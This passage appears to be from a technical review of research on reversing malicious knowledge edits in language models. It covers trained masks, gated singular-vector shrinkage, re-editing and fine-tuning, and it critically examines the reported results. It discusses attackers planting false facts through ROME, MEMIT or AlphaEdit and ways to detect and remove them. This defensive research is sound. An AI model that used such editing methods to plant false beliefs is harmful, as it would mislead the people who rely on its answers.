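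The sparsity loss is the share of weights that the mask deletes, with a penalty if that share exceeds 10 percent. The preservation loss, L_KL, is the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the masked model's. Training therefore uses the original answers twice, through the restoration loss and through the original model's probabilities.

### Results on new edits

Holmov and colleagues tested the masks on 1,700 ROME edits and 1,000 MEMIT edits that they had kept out of training. In the table, an edit counts as reversed if the original object is more probable than the edited one. The next column gives reversal accuracy, a stricter measure. Perplexity is listed for the original, edited and masked models, in that order.

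| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Edits reversed | Same top word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
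| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

Before masking, the edited model's top word matched the original model's on 14 percent of prompts for MEMIT on GPT2-XL, and on about 3 percent or fewer in the other settings. The MEMIT result on GPT2-XL is striking because the mask applied to only one of the five edited layers. It deleted less than 1 percent of the five layers' combined weights and left the edit's changes to the other four layers in place.

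On GPT2-XL, the ROME mask reversed 83 percent of the training edits and almost as large a share of new edits. On Qwen2.5, it reversed 87 percent of the training edits but only 68 percent of new ones, so part of that mask's effect is specific to its training facts. Holmov and colleagues also tested the ROME masks on edits to ten relations they had left out of training. The masks reversed 77 percent of these edits on GPT2-XL and 59 percent on Llama 3.2.

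The masks partly repaired the general damage that ROME does to GPT2-XL. In one collapsed model, perplexity fell from about 22 million to 55. Caddeo and colleagues, by comparison, found that counter-edits fixed none of their collapsed models. But in four of the six settings, masking raised perplexity further. For MEMIT on Llama 3.2, perplexity rose from 14 percent to 32 percent above the original model's.

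Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, repeated the test with five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The masks restored the original top word on 62 to 83 percent of new edits. Masks trained on one method's edits restored it on an average of 56 to 79 percent of edits by the other methods, depending on the model and the training method.

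### Overattention as an explanation

An attention step has several heads. Each head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit makes the signal at the subject's last token so strong that heads in later layers attend to it too much. These heads carry "krypton" to the end of the prompt, where it outweighs "radium". The researchers call this overattention and argue that edits succeed because of it.

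They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the model into scores for possible next words, to estimate how much each block adds to the answer's score. In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and the contributions of later attention blocks also rose sharply. In Llama 3.2, the main rise in attention contributions came later, in layers 19 to 21. Feed-forward blocks after the edited layer contributed roughly as much as before the edit. The masks removed most or all of the rise in attention contributions and kept the later feed-forward contributions close to the original model's.

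These measurements show how much the attention blocks add to the answer but not where the heads attend. For example, a head that gives the subject a weight of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the answer's score if the subject's vector carries a signal of 1. If the edit raises that signal to 5, the same head adds 1.0, even though its weight on the subject is still 0.2.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured attention weights directly in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* and found overattention in edited models. They studied a side effect in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York also answers "New York" when asked about the tower's color. In GPT-J, this error was more likely when attention shifted more, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in two tests.

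Their results also suggest that many edits can succeed with less attention to the subject. They added a penalty to ROME for heads that attended to the subject more than any head in the same layer of the unedited model did. On GPT-J, the efficacy score fell only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. The correct answer beat the edited object on 28 percent of unrelated questions about the subject, up from 12 percent without the penalty. The unedited model scored 80 percent, so the penalty left much of the side effect in place.

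In a stricter test on 100 facts, Wang and colleagues prevented ROME's search for v\* from using the attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the edited object a probability above 95 percent. Among the other half, the success rate fell from 98 to 71 percent. Overattention thus seems to help with difficult edits, but probably not every edit depends on it.

Holmov and colleagues make the stronger claim that the weights under the mask are necessary for editing. When they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They report no control with a random mask of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to these particular weights. ROME also computes its update without accounting for the mask, so if the mask deletes part of the update, the matrix no longer returns v\* for the subject's key. An editing method that accounted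 for the mask could compensate using the remaining weights, or change another layer.

The mask offers little protection against malicious edits, although Holmov and colleagues suggest using it for that purpose. Anyone who downloads a model controls the software that runs it and can leave the mask out. If the developer instead stores the mask's zeros in the weight file, an ordinary edit can overwrite them.

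### Recovering the original answer without training

Other researchers have found the original answer in edited models without training anything to produce it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J by making it answer "dummy" instead. They gave an attacker 20 guesses at each deleted answer. When the attacker used the logit lens to take the highest-scoring words from the model's intermediate layers, the guesses included the answer up to 38 percent of the time. Rewording the question and sampling the model's replies succeeded 29 percent of the time.

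Patil and colleagues also tested edits that replace the true answer with a false one, as a malicious edit does. On CounterFact, guesses drawn from the intermediate layers included the original answer 99 percent of the time, while rewording the question recovered it 20 percent of the time. On zsRE, these figures were only 21 and 10 percent. The test was whether the answer appeared in a list of twenty guesses, which is easier than getting the model to state it. Twenty guesses is also a lot for a question about someone's native language.

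Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the original answer when certain text comes first. For example, they edited a model to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden, but it went back to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

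Llama 3 returned to the original answer in 55 percent of ROME cases and 73 percent of AlphaEdit cases when a Wikipedia summary of that answer came before the question. With a question like the one about Biden, the rates were 38 and 35 percent. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted.

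More importantly, all of their added texts point to the original answer, and most name it outright. The model might therefore be copying the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in later layers. Switching off the most active of these heads in ROME-edited Llama 3 lowered the original answer's average probability from 57 to 36 percent. But switching off heads that only copy a name from the prompt would also lower it. A better test would check whether text about a wrong answer that the model never gave changes its output just as easily.

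The method in *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It uses only the altered model, requires no training, and recovered the original response within five guesses in 74.5 percent of cases.

### Whether the mask uncovers the answer or teaches it

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the original facts remain encoded in the edited model. But they trained the mask to produce the original answers, and choosing which weights to delete can teach a network new behavior. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that trained masks performed about as well as fine-tuning on eleven language tasks. Masks can even make a network with random weights useful. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), a mask alone gave such a network 80 percent accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits,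 and *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that masked random networks can match trained ones.

This is possible because deleting a negative weight raises the output. For example, if a row of the matrix is (3, −2), the key (1, 1) returns 1, but deleting the −2 makes it return 3. The mask for GPT2-XL involves about 10 million choices of whether to delete a weight, so its success on 3,000 training facts is weak evidence of what the model remembered.

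The results on new edits are better evidence, because nothing in training linked those subjects to their original answers. Still, a mask that made common answers such as "French" more likely would get some of the test facts right, since the 3,000 training facts have only 236 different original objects and the main test uses the same ten relations. The results on new relations make this explanation less likely, especially on GPT2-XL.

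The mask may be compensating for the edits in some way other than removing them. If it simply removed them, one would expect it to delete the weights that the edits had changed most. But on GPT2-XL, only 18 percent of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most, and the edits had changed the deleted weights only about a tenth as much as the matrix as a whole.

Holmov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that involves no training on answers. They zeroed the 30 percent of weights that each edit had changed most, which reversed more than 90 percent of edits on both GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2. This result and those from deleting the largest components support their conclusion better than the trained mask does, because the original answer must come from what is left of the model. Losing an edit doesn't always bring back the original answer, though. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your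 Edits?* (2025) describes a model that lost an edit during later training and answered "London" instead of the original "Paris".

In another check, Baser, Yeo and colleagues applied the masks to unedited models. If the masks taught models to answer factual questions correctly, accuracy should have risen, but it fell in all but one of 15 settings. On GPT2-XL, it dropped from 22 percent to between 4 and 14 percent, while on Llama 3 it hardly changed.

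Their own repair method shows that training toward the original answers can do more than reverse an edit. They trained 16 vectors to place in front of the prompt and left the weights unchanged. This restored the original top word for 80 percent of new edits. But the same vectors raised the accuracy of unedited Llama 3 from 53 percent to between 63 and 77 percent, so they weren't just restoring its earlier behavior. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't show that the knowledge is intact inside the model.

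Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test for unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something. They fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from those. The models regained 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Training and testing a mask on facts separated in this way would give much stronger evidence about editing.

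After an edit, a model probably retains enough information to reproduce most of its original answers. The evidence doesn't show that the edited layer still stores the fact, and the ROME formula implies that the layer loses at least the value at one key. The evidence also doesn't show that every fact survives, since the masks failed to restore the top word on 22 to 40 percent of new edits. Such a failure could mean either that the information is gone or that it remains but the mask didn't recover it. Some facts may also have been barely present before the edit, since the unedited GPT2-XL gave the original objects an average probability of only 4.5 percent.

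### What a defender would need

Once trained, a mask can reverse an edit even if the defender doesn't know which fact changed, but training it requires much more than the altered model. The defender has to know which layer the attacker edited, because each mask fits one matrix. They also need hundreds or thousands of example edits to that layer, with the original object for each, and the original model's output probabilities. Ideally the examples come from the attacker's own method, though tests across methods suggest that a related method often works. Training took about 40 GPU-hours for ROME and 15 for MEMIT.

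A defender who has the original model can usually restore it. The mask could be more useful if a developer trained it in advance and published it with the model. Someone who later had only an altered copy, perhaps one with further training worth keeping, could then apply the mask. Holmov and colleagues tested their masks only on models with no changes other than the edits, so it isn't known whether a mask would still work after further training.

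For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, such a defender would probably do better by deleting the largest components, which restored the original next word on 94 percent of prompts. The mask has a clearer advantage for MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5. It restored the top word on 60 percent of prompts, while Youssef and colleagues restored it on at most 49 percent by deleting components after 1,000 edits.

Applying the mask after a false alarm can also reduce a model's accuracy, as it did in unedited GPT2-XL. The mask can remove legitimate edits along with malicious ones, as deleting components can.

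## Reversing some edits and keeping others

A company may want to repair a downloaded model whose publisher corrected hundreds of outdated facts but also planted a few false ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a method designed to remove the false facts and keep the corrections.

In this setting, the repairer has only the edited model, without the original weights or a log of edits. The repairer also has a list of subjects and relations, such as the Hellenic Army and its headquarters, that someone has already identified as harmful edits. For each one, the repairer writes a prompt worded differently from the attacker's. The repairer doesn't know the original answers or which other facts the publisher edited. The aim is to make the model respond like the original on the listed facts and like the edited model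 on all other edited facts.

### Shrinking part of a component

The method starts from the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix, a sum of components σuvᵀ. Jiang and colleagues separate the r largest components from the rest, with r = 256 for GPT2-XL and 512 for larger models. They suppose that each of these large components contains parts of several edits, and that each edit depends on only a few entries of u and v. If so, a repairer could remove one edit by shrinking its entries and leaving the other entries alone, whereas Youssef and colleagues would delete the large components entirely.

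Part of their evidence comes from AdaEdit, an editing method by Li and Chu. An AdaEdit update still works well when reduced to its top singular vectors and the largest entries in them. This suggests that an edit needs few entries, but not that different edits use different entries.

A small example shows what the method could gain over deletion. As before, the first entry of an output stands for Athens and the second for Glasgow. Suppose the edited matrix is [0.8 −0.6; 3 4]. The Hellenic Army has the key (1, 0), and an attacker has changed its recorded location to Glasgow. Another organization has the key (0, 1), and a legitimate edit has recorded its real move to Glasgow. The largest component is [0 0; 3 4], with size 5, u = (0, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so it contains both edits.

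| Key | Edited output | After deleting the component | After shrinking the first entry of v to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Hellenic Army | (0.8, 3) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 1), the organization that moved | (−0.6, 4) | (−0.6, 0) | (−0.6, 4) |

Both repairs return the army to Athens, but only the second keeps the legitimate edit. The example is easy because each subject uses its own entry of v, whereas real keys have thousands of entries and different subjects' keys overlap.

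Jiang and colleagues attach a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of u and v in the r largest components. A gate near 1 keeps the entry, and a gate near 0 removes it. One GPT2-XL matrix needs about 2 million gates. After multiplying each vector by its gates g, the method restores the vector's length to 1:

ũ = (g ⊙ u) / ‖g ⊙ u‖

The method treats v in the same way. The repaired matrix is the untouched remainder plus the sum of the new components σũṽᵀ.

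This renormalization keeps each component at its original size, so shrinking some entries enlarges the others. In the example, v becomes (0, 1) and the other organization's output becomes (−0.6, 5), which strengthens the legitimate edit. Renormalization also cancels any shrinkage that affects all entries equally, so training begins with exactly the edited model even though all gates start at 0.9.

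### Training without the original model

Training the gates requires a target, but the repairer doesn't have the original model. Jiang and colleagues therefore build a reference model by deleting all of the r largest components from the edited matrix, and use its answers to the listed prompts as an estimate of what the original model would have said. The reference model has also lost most of the other edits, but this doesn't matter because training uses its output only on the listed facts.

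Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = λ_ref L_ref + λ_int L_int

The reference loss, L_ref, is the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of the reference model and those of the repaired model, averaged over the listed prompts. Minimizing it moves the repaired model away from the false answers.

The intervention loss, L_int, limits where the repair acts. Locate-then-edit methods write a fact at the last token of the subject, so the repair should mainly change the layer's output there. For every other token in the prompt, with key k, the loss adds the squared length of (W_dom − W′_dom)k, where W_dom is the sum of the r largest components before gating and W′_dom is their sum afterward. Neither loss uses the edits that the repairer wants to keep, because the repairer doesn't know what they are.

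The method adds a small random vector to the subject's key during training so that the repair also works with other wordings. When an edit spans several layers, the method repairs the highest layer first and works down.

### Gating compared with re-editing

Jiang and colleagues compared gating with re-editing, which tries to undo the attack by using AlphaEdit on the same layers. Re-editing takes the reference model's next-word probabilities as its target, so, like gating, it doesn't need the original answer.

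For the main test, they made 100 edits with each method and then reversed 50 of them at once. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of reversed facts on which the next token matched the original model's, and the second is the percentage of retained facts on which it matched the edited model's. The prompts are rewordings of the ones used for editing, and the results are averages of two runs.

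| Dataset, method and model | Reversed facts before repair | Reference model | Gating | Re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME, GPT2-XL | 21 | 95 / 21 | 96 / 74 | 85 / 85 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 47 | 83 / 48 | 82 / 84 | 79 / 90 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 33 | 83 / 34 | 84 / 84 | 81 / 96 |
| CounterFact, ROME, Llama 3 | 28 | 79 / 31 | 76 / 84 | 76 / 91 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, Llama 3 | 21 | 61 / 24 | 59 / 55 | 59 / 77 |
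| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 26 | 51 / 35 | 50 / 57 | 51 / 79 |
| zsRE, ROME, GPT2-XL | 6 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 77 | 99 / 47 |
| zsRE, ROME, Llama 3 | 3 | 79 / 4 | 73 / 87 | 61 / 86 |
| zsRE, MEMIT, Llama 3 | 3 | 57 / 4 | 47 / 49 | 38 / 47 |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 5 | 44 / 11 | 41 / 49 | 40 / 46 |

On CounterFact, gating restored the original next token about as often as the reference model did, while keeping far more of the other edits. It worked best on GPT2-XL and on ROME edits, which change a single layer.

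The retention figures overstate how well edits were kept, because many CounterFact edits didn't carry over to the reworded prompts. Where an edit didn't carry over, the edited and original models give the same next token, so even a repair that removed every edit would score well above zero. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, gating retained 57 percent, but the reference model, which isn't designed to keep any edits, scored 35 percent.

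On CounterFact, re-editing retained more of the other edits in every setting and usually restored the reversed facts about as well as gating did. The main exceptions were on GPT2-XL, where gating restored 11 points more with ROME and 14 points more with SimIE, a technique that adapts ROME to long series of edits. On zsRE, gating usually retained more of the other edits. With AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL, for example, gating retained 77 percent and re-editing 53 percent. On Llama 3, gating's advantage was 24 points with SimIE but only 1 to 3 points with the other three methods, which is too small to mean much with two runs. On GPT-J, however, re-editing retained more of the MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits on zsRE.

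Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing does worse on zsRE because some subjects appear in several edits, so a new edit to one fact disturbs others about the same subject. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) explain in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* that AlphaEdit can normally protect earlier edits because its formula includes their keys. A repairer without a log doesn't have those keys.

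The choice of settings may also have helped gating. For 50 reversals, Jiang and colleagues set the weight of the intervention loss to 100 on CounterFact and 10,000 on zsRE, while AlphaEdit ran with its default settings on both. The higher weight penalizes side effects more heavily, which could account for some of gating's better retention on zsRE. Someone reversing unknown edits would also have to choose this weight without being able to measure retention.

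When the repairer reverses only one fact, re-editing has a clearer advantage. These are the average KL divergences from the edited model on the retained CounterFact edits, where lower is better:

| Method and model | Gating, 50 facts | Gating, one fact | Re-editing, 50 facts | Re-editing, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 0.497 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.002 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
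| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 0.211 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| ROME, Llama 3 | 0.239 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 | 1.634 | 0.259 | 0.380 | 0.008 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 1.096 | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.010 |

Gating restored the reversed fact slightly more often than re-editing in some settings. For ROME edits on GPT2-XL, for example, gating succeeded 95 percent of the time and re-editing 87 percent. But re-editing left the other edits almost unchanged, and on zsRE too it usually disturbed them less than gating did. Re-editing is probably the better choice for reversing a single known edit.

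Re-editing with the attacker's own method, as Caddeo and colleagues did in their counter-edit experiments, generally damaged more of the other edits than re-editing with AlphaEdit. When the attacker had used ROME on Llama 3, re-editing with ROME retained 72 percent of the CounterFact edits and 25 percent of the zsRE edits, compared with 91 and 86 percent for AlphaEdit. A repairer therefore doesn't need to identify the attacker's method, but still needs to know which layers it changed, both for gating and for re-editing.

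### What makes the repair selective

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and repeated the 50-fact reversal on ROME edits. Without the reference loss, the model stayed almost identical to the edited one. Without renormalization, reversal hardly changed, but GPT2-XL's retention fell from 74 to 61 percent on CounterFact and from 77 to 68 percent on zsRE.

Removing the intervention loss harmed the other edits the most. On CounterFact, retention of those edits fell from 74 to 23 percent on GPT2-XL and from 84 to 30 percent on Llama 3, about the same as when the components were deleted. On zsRE, GPT2-XL retained only 6 percent of them.

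This result weakens their conclusion that different edits occupy largely separate entries within the components. They infer this because the retained edits survive even though training includes no term for them. But if the entries were separate enough, gating should have spared most of the other edits even without the intervention loss. The selectivity seems to depend heavily on confining the change to the subject's last token. Re-editing also targets that token, and it keeps many of the other edits without gating any entries.

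### The attacker's own wording

The gates learn from the repairer's prompts, so they might correct those prompts and leave the edit in place for others. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving the repaired models the original editing prompts, which they hadn't used in training. These are the results for 50 reversed ROME edits:

| Dataset and model | Reversed, reworded prompts | Reversed, original prompts | Retained, original prompts |
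|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 96% | 59% | 89% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 76% | 46% | 100% |
| zsRE, GPT2-XL | 97% | 71% | 92% |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 73% | 56% | 93% |

Before the repair, at most 3 percent of the original prompts produced the original model's next token, so the repair extends beyond the wording used in training, though it is much less complete on those prompts. An edit is probably strongest on the prompt that created it, which would also explain why the retained edits survive so well on their original prompts.

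The random vectors added during training help with this problem. Without them, Llama 3's KL divergence from the original model on zsRE prompts was 3.24, compared with 1.15 for the full method. Gating both u and v also helps. Gating only v restored 74 percent of CounterFact facts in Llama 3 on the reworded prompts, almost as many as the full method, but only 12 percent on the original ones.

All these scores compare only the next token. In one sample, Llama 3 continued a sentence about restaurants around the New York neighborhood of Hamilton Heights with "the famous Sylvia's Restaurant". The edited model named Subway, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell instead. The repaired model returned to "the famous Sylvia's" but ended the sentence differently from the original model.

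Jiang and colleagues tested whether correcting the next token is enough by making edited models begin with the original model's first token, then comparing the tokens that followed with the original model's. Depending on the model and editing method, 37 to 57 percent of the later tokens matched. The researchers consider this sufficient, but it means correcting the first token often doesn't restore the rest of the sentence.

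### After 1,000 edits

Jiang and colleagues also reversed 50 edits in models with 1,000 edits, which left 950 to retain. They excluded ROME because it performs poorly after so many successive edits. The table shows results on reworded prompts, using the same pairs of percentages as before.

| Dataset, method and model | Reversed facts before repair | Reference model | Gating | Re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
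| CounterFact, MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 22 | 82 / 21 | 79 / 61 | 73 / 74 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 27 | 82 / 29 | 80 / 76 | 79 / 89 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, Llama 3 | 0 | 63 / 0 | 30 / 28 | 0 / 100 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 21 | 56 / 24 | 55 / 44 | 62 / 56 |
| zsRE, MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 6 | 100 / 8 | 98 / 72 | 100 / 41 |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 13 | 100 / 7 | 98 / 81 | 100 / 58 |
| zsRE, MEMIT, Llama 3 | 0 | 51 / 0 | 2 / 38 | 0 / 90 |
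| zsRE, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 9 | 47 / 10 | 46 / 43 | 37 / 14 |

Re-editing still retains more edits than gating on CounterFact, while gating usually retains more on zsRE. Reversal on GPT2-XL is nearly as good as after 100 edits, but on CounterFact gating now loses about a quarter of the AlphaEdit edits and more than a third of the MEMIT edits. Jiang and colleagues think that edits increasingly share the same entries as they accumulate. Re-editing is also erratic on zsRE, where its 41 percent retention for MEMIT on GPT2-XL has a standard deviation of 33 points.

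Neither re-editing nor gating works for MEMIT edits to Llama 3. Re-editing reversed none of the chosen edits, so its high retention of the others only means that it barely changed the model. Gating reversed few of the chosen edits and removed most of the others. The 1,000 edits may already have damaged the model, since its next token matched the original model's on none of the reworded CounterFact prompts, compared with 21 percent after 100 edits.

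### Errors in the list and in the target

One limit Jiang and colleagues name is that their method relies on someone else to list the harmful edits. They didn't test what happens when the list contains mistakes. If it omits a harmful edit, the method will tend to preserve that edit, as it does any edit not on the list. If it includes a useful edit by mistake, the method will target that edit for removal.

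Current detectors are likely to make such mistakes. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's internal vectors and next-word probabilities. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, it detected 77 percent of the edited facts, and 79 percent of the facts it flagged had been edited. It did better on ROME edits. In all these tests, however, the researchers knew which editing method to train on.

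The test also had about as many edited facts as unedited ones, whereas a real model will have far more unedited ones. At the same error rates, someone screening 10,000 facts, 100 of them edited, would correctly flag about 77 edited facts and wrongly flag about 2,000 unedited ones.

Anyone repairing a model also has to separate harmful edits from useful ones. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish several kinds of harmful edit from ordinary factual updates and from unedited facts. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.745. The researchers warn that an error rate of about 25 percent is still a significant risk. They used different editing methods from Jiang and colleagues, so the score may not hold for ROME, MEMIT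 or AlphaEdit.

The other limit is the accuracy of the estimated target. If the reference model gives the wrong answer, training makes the gates reproduce it. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the reference model matched the original on only 51 percent of the reversed CounterFact facts, and gating reached 50 percent. Re-editing reached 51 percent with the same target, so a better way of adjusting the weights probably wouldn't help much here.

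A better estimate of how many components to delete might help, since Youssef and colleagues got their best results on AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 by deleting far more than 512 components per matrix. But someone repairing a model without access to the original can't check how many to delete.

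## Fine-tuning an edited model

Fine-tuning doesn't require the repairer to know which layers the attacker changed, unlike deleting, masking or gating parts of the weights. Many people who download a model fine-tune it to adapt it to their own work. Their training data usually has nothing to do with the edited facts, so this removes an edit only by accident. A repairer can instead fine-tune on data that states the correct facts.

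In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), later retitled *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues measured how well edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. They tested more than 200 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. For each, they made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the model on 170,000 common-sense questions, most of them multiple-choice.

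They fine-tuned in three ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, which SoLA uses to store its edits, freezes each weight matrix W and trains only two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. DoRA also trains B and A, but uses them only to change the direction of each column of W, and learns the column's length separately.

LoRA and DoRA freeze the model's weights W, so the attacker's update matrix stays in them and the trained adapter only counteracts it. Removing the adapter restores the malicious edit, unless the developer has merged the adapter into W.

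### How much the edits decay

These are the success rates for 1,000 edits with zsRE facts. An edit succeeds on zsRE if the edited object is the model's most probable answer.

| Method and model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
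| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of MEMIT's edits to GPT-J by only 0.4 points, but it removed about three-quarters of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2. Averaged over all the zsRE settings, the success rate fell by about a sixth of its starting value on GPT-J and by about two-fifths on GPT2-XL and Llama 2. Edits made in large batches usually decayed more. With MEMIT on GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 10 points when the model had 100 edits and by 30 points when it had 10,000.

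Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA or DoRA. This holds on average, but the difference comes from Llama 2 and from AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL. On GPT-J, full fine-tuning removed fewer zsRE edits than LoRA at every number of edits. The researchers suggest that GPT-J is more stable because its feed-forward matrices are larger, but matrix size can't explain why LoRA removed more edits than full fine-tuning from the same model. Full fine-tuning may have changed GPT-J's weights very little.

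The training data also affects how many edits survive fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of the settings with HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions, instead of the common-sense questions. Fewer edits survived in five of the six. The largest difference was for 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, where the edit success rate after fine-tuning with DoRA was 76 percent with HotpotQA and 90 percent with the common-sense data.

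The drop in success rate can understate how many edits are lost, because fine-tuning occasionally makes a failed edit work. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of edits that succeed before fine-tuning and fail afterward. Suppose 95 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning and 85 work after it, including five that had failed before. The success rate has fallen by 10 points, but the model has lost 15 edits, so the flip ratio is 15 percent.

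For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J with zsRE facts, the flip ratio was 15.6 percent with LoRA and 3.6 percent with full fine-tuning. The published flip ratios for CounterFact are harder to trust, and the success rates are safer evidence. With 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the published ratio is 3 percent, but none can have flipped because every edit succeeded both before and after LoRA. With 10,000 edits, the published ratio is 22.4 percent, but the success rate fell by only 4.8 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to failed edits that began to work after fine-tuning, but fewer than 1 percent of the 10,000 edits had failed beforehand, too few to explain the gap.

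### Why AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile

After 100 zsRE edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the edit success rate by 10 points for MEMIT and 35 points for AlphaEdit. Cheng and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's larger drop to the projection it uses to protect existing facts.

The projection could make an edit fragile because it lets the update act only on the part of the subject's key that the preserved keys don't share. Suppose this part makes up a tenth of the key's length. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, it also changes the key they produce, and a shift of only 5 percent of the key's length can halve the part the edit depends on, which halves the edit's effect. Fine-tuning isn't restricted in this way and can change the weights in any direction.

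Measurements of the models' internal vectors also suggest that weaker edits disappear first. Edits that later disappeared had changed these vectors less than edits that survived, although this comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind. Fine-tuning changed the vectors much more than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction.

Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. For 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate from 93 to 78 percent and AlphaEdit's from 100 to 89 percent.

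### Training only some of the layers

If an edit sits in a few layers, training only those layers might remove it more thoroughly. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, using AlphaEdit to edit facts from CounterFact. They measured success with the efficacy score. The task score is the average accuracy on the common-sense tasks.

| Layers trained | Edit success, 100 edits | Task score, 100 edits | Edit success, 1,000 edits | Task score, 1,000 edits |
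|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.0% | 81.7% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 65.4% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 72.5% |

The paper concludes that training fewer layers removes more edits, but the two success rates in the first row are probably wrong. They match the DoRA results for GPT2-XL in its main table, which lists 61.0 and 56.9 percent for Llama 2. If those figures are right, training all the layers removes slightly more edits than training some of them, and it also gives the best task scores. Training only the edited layers would then lower task performance by about 16 points without removing more edits.

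The result for unedited layers doesn't depend on the first row. More than a quarter of the edits failed after training that left the edited matrices unchanged. The layers before an edit compute the key that activates it, and the layers after the edit turn the new value into an answer, so a change to either can disable the edit.

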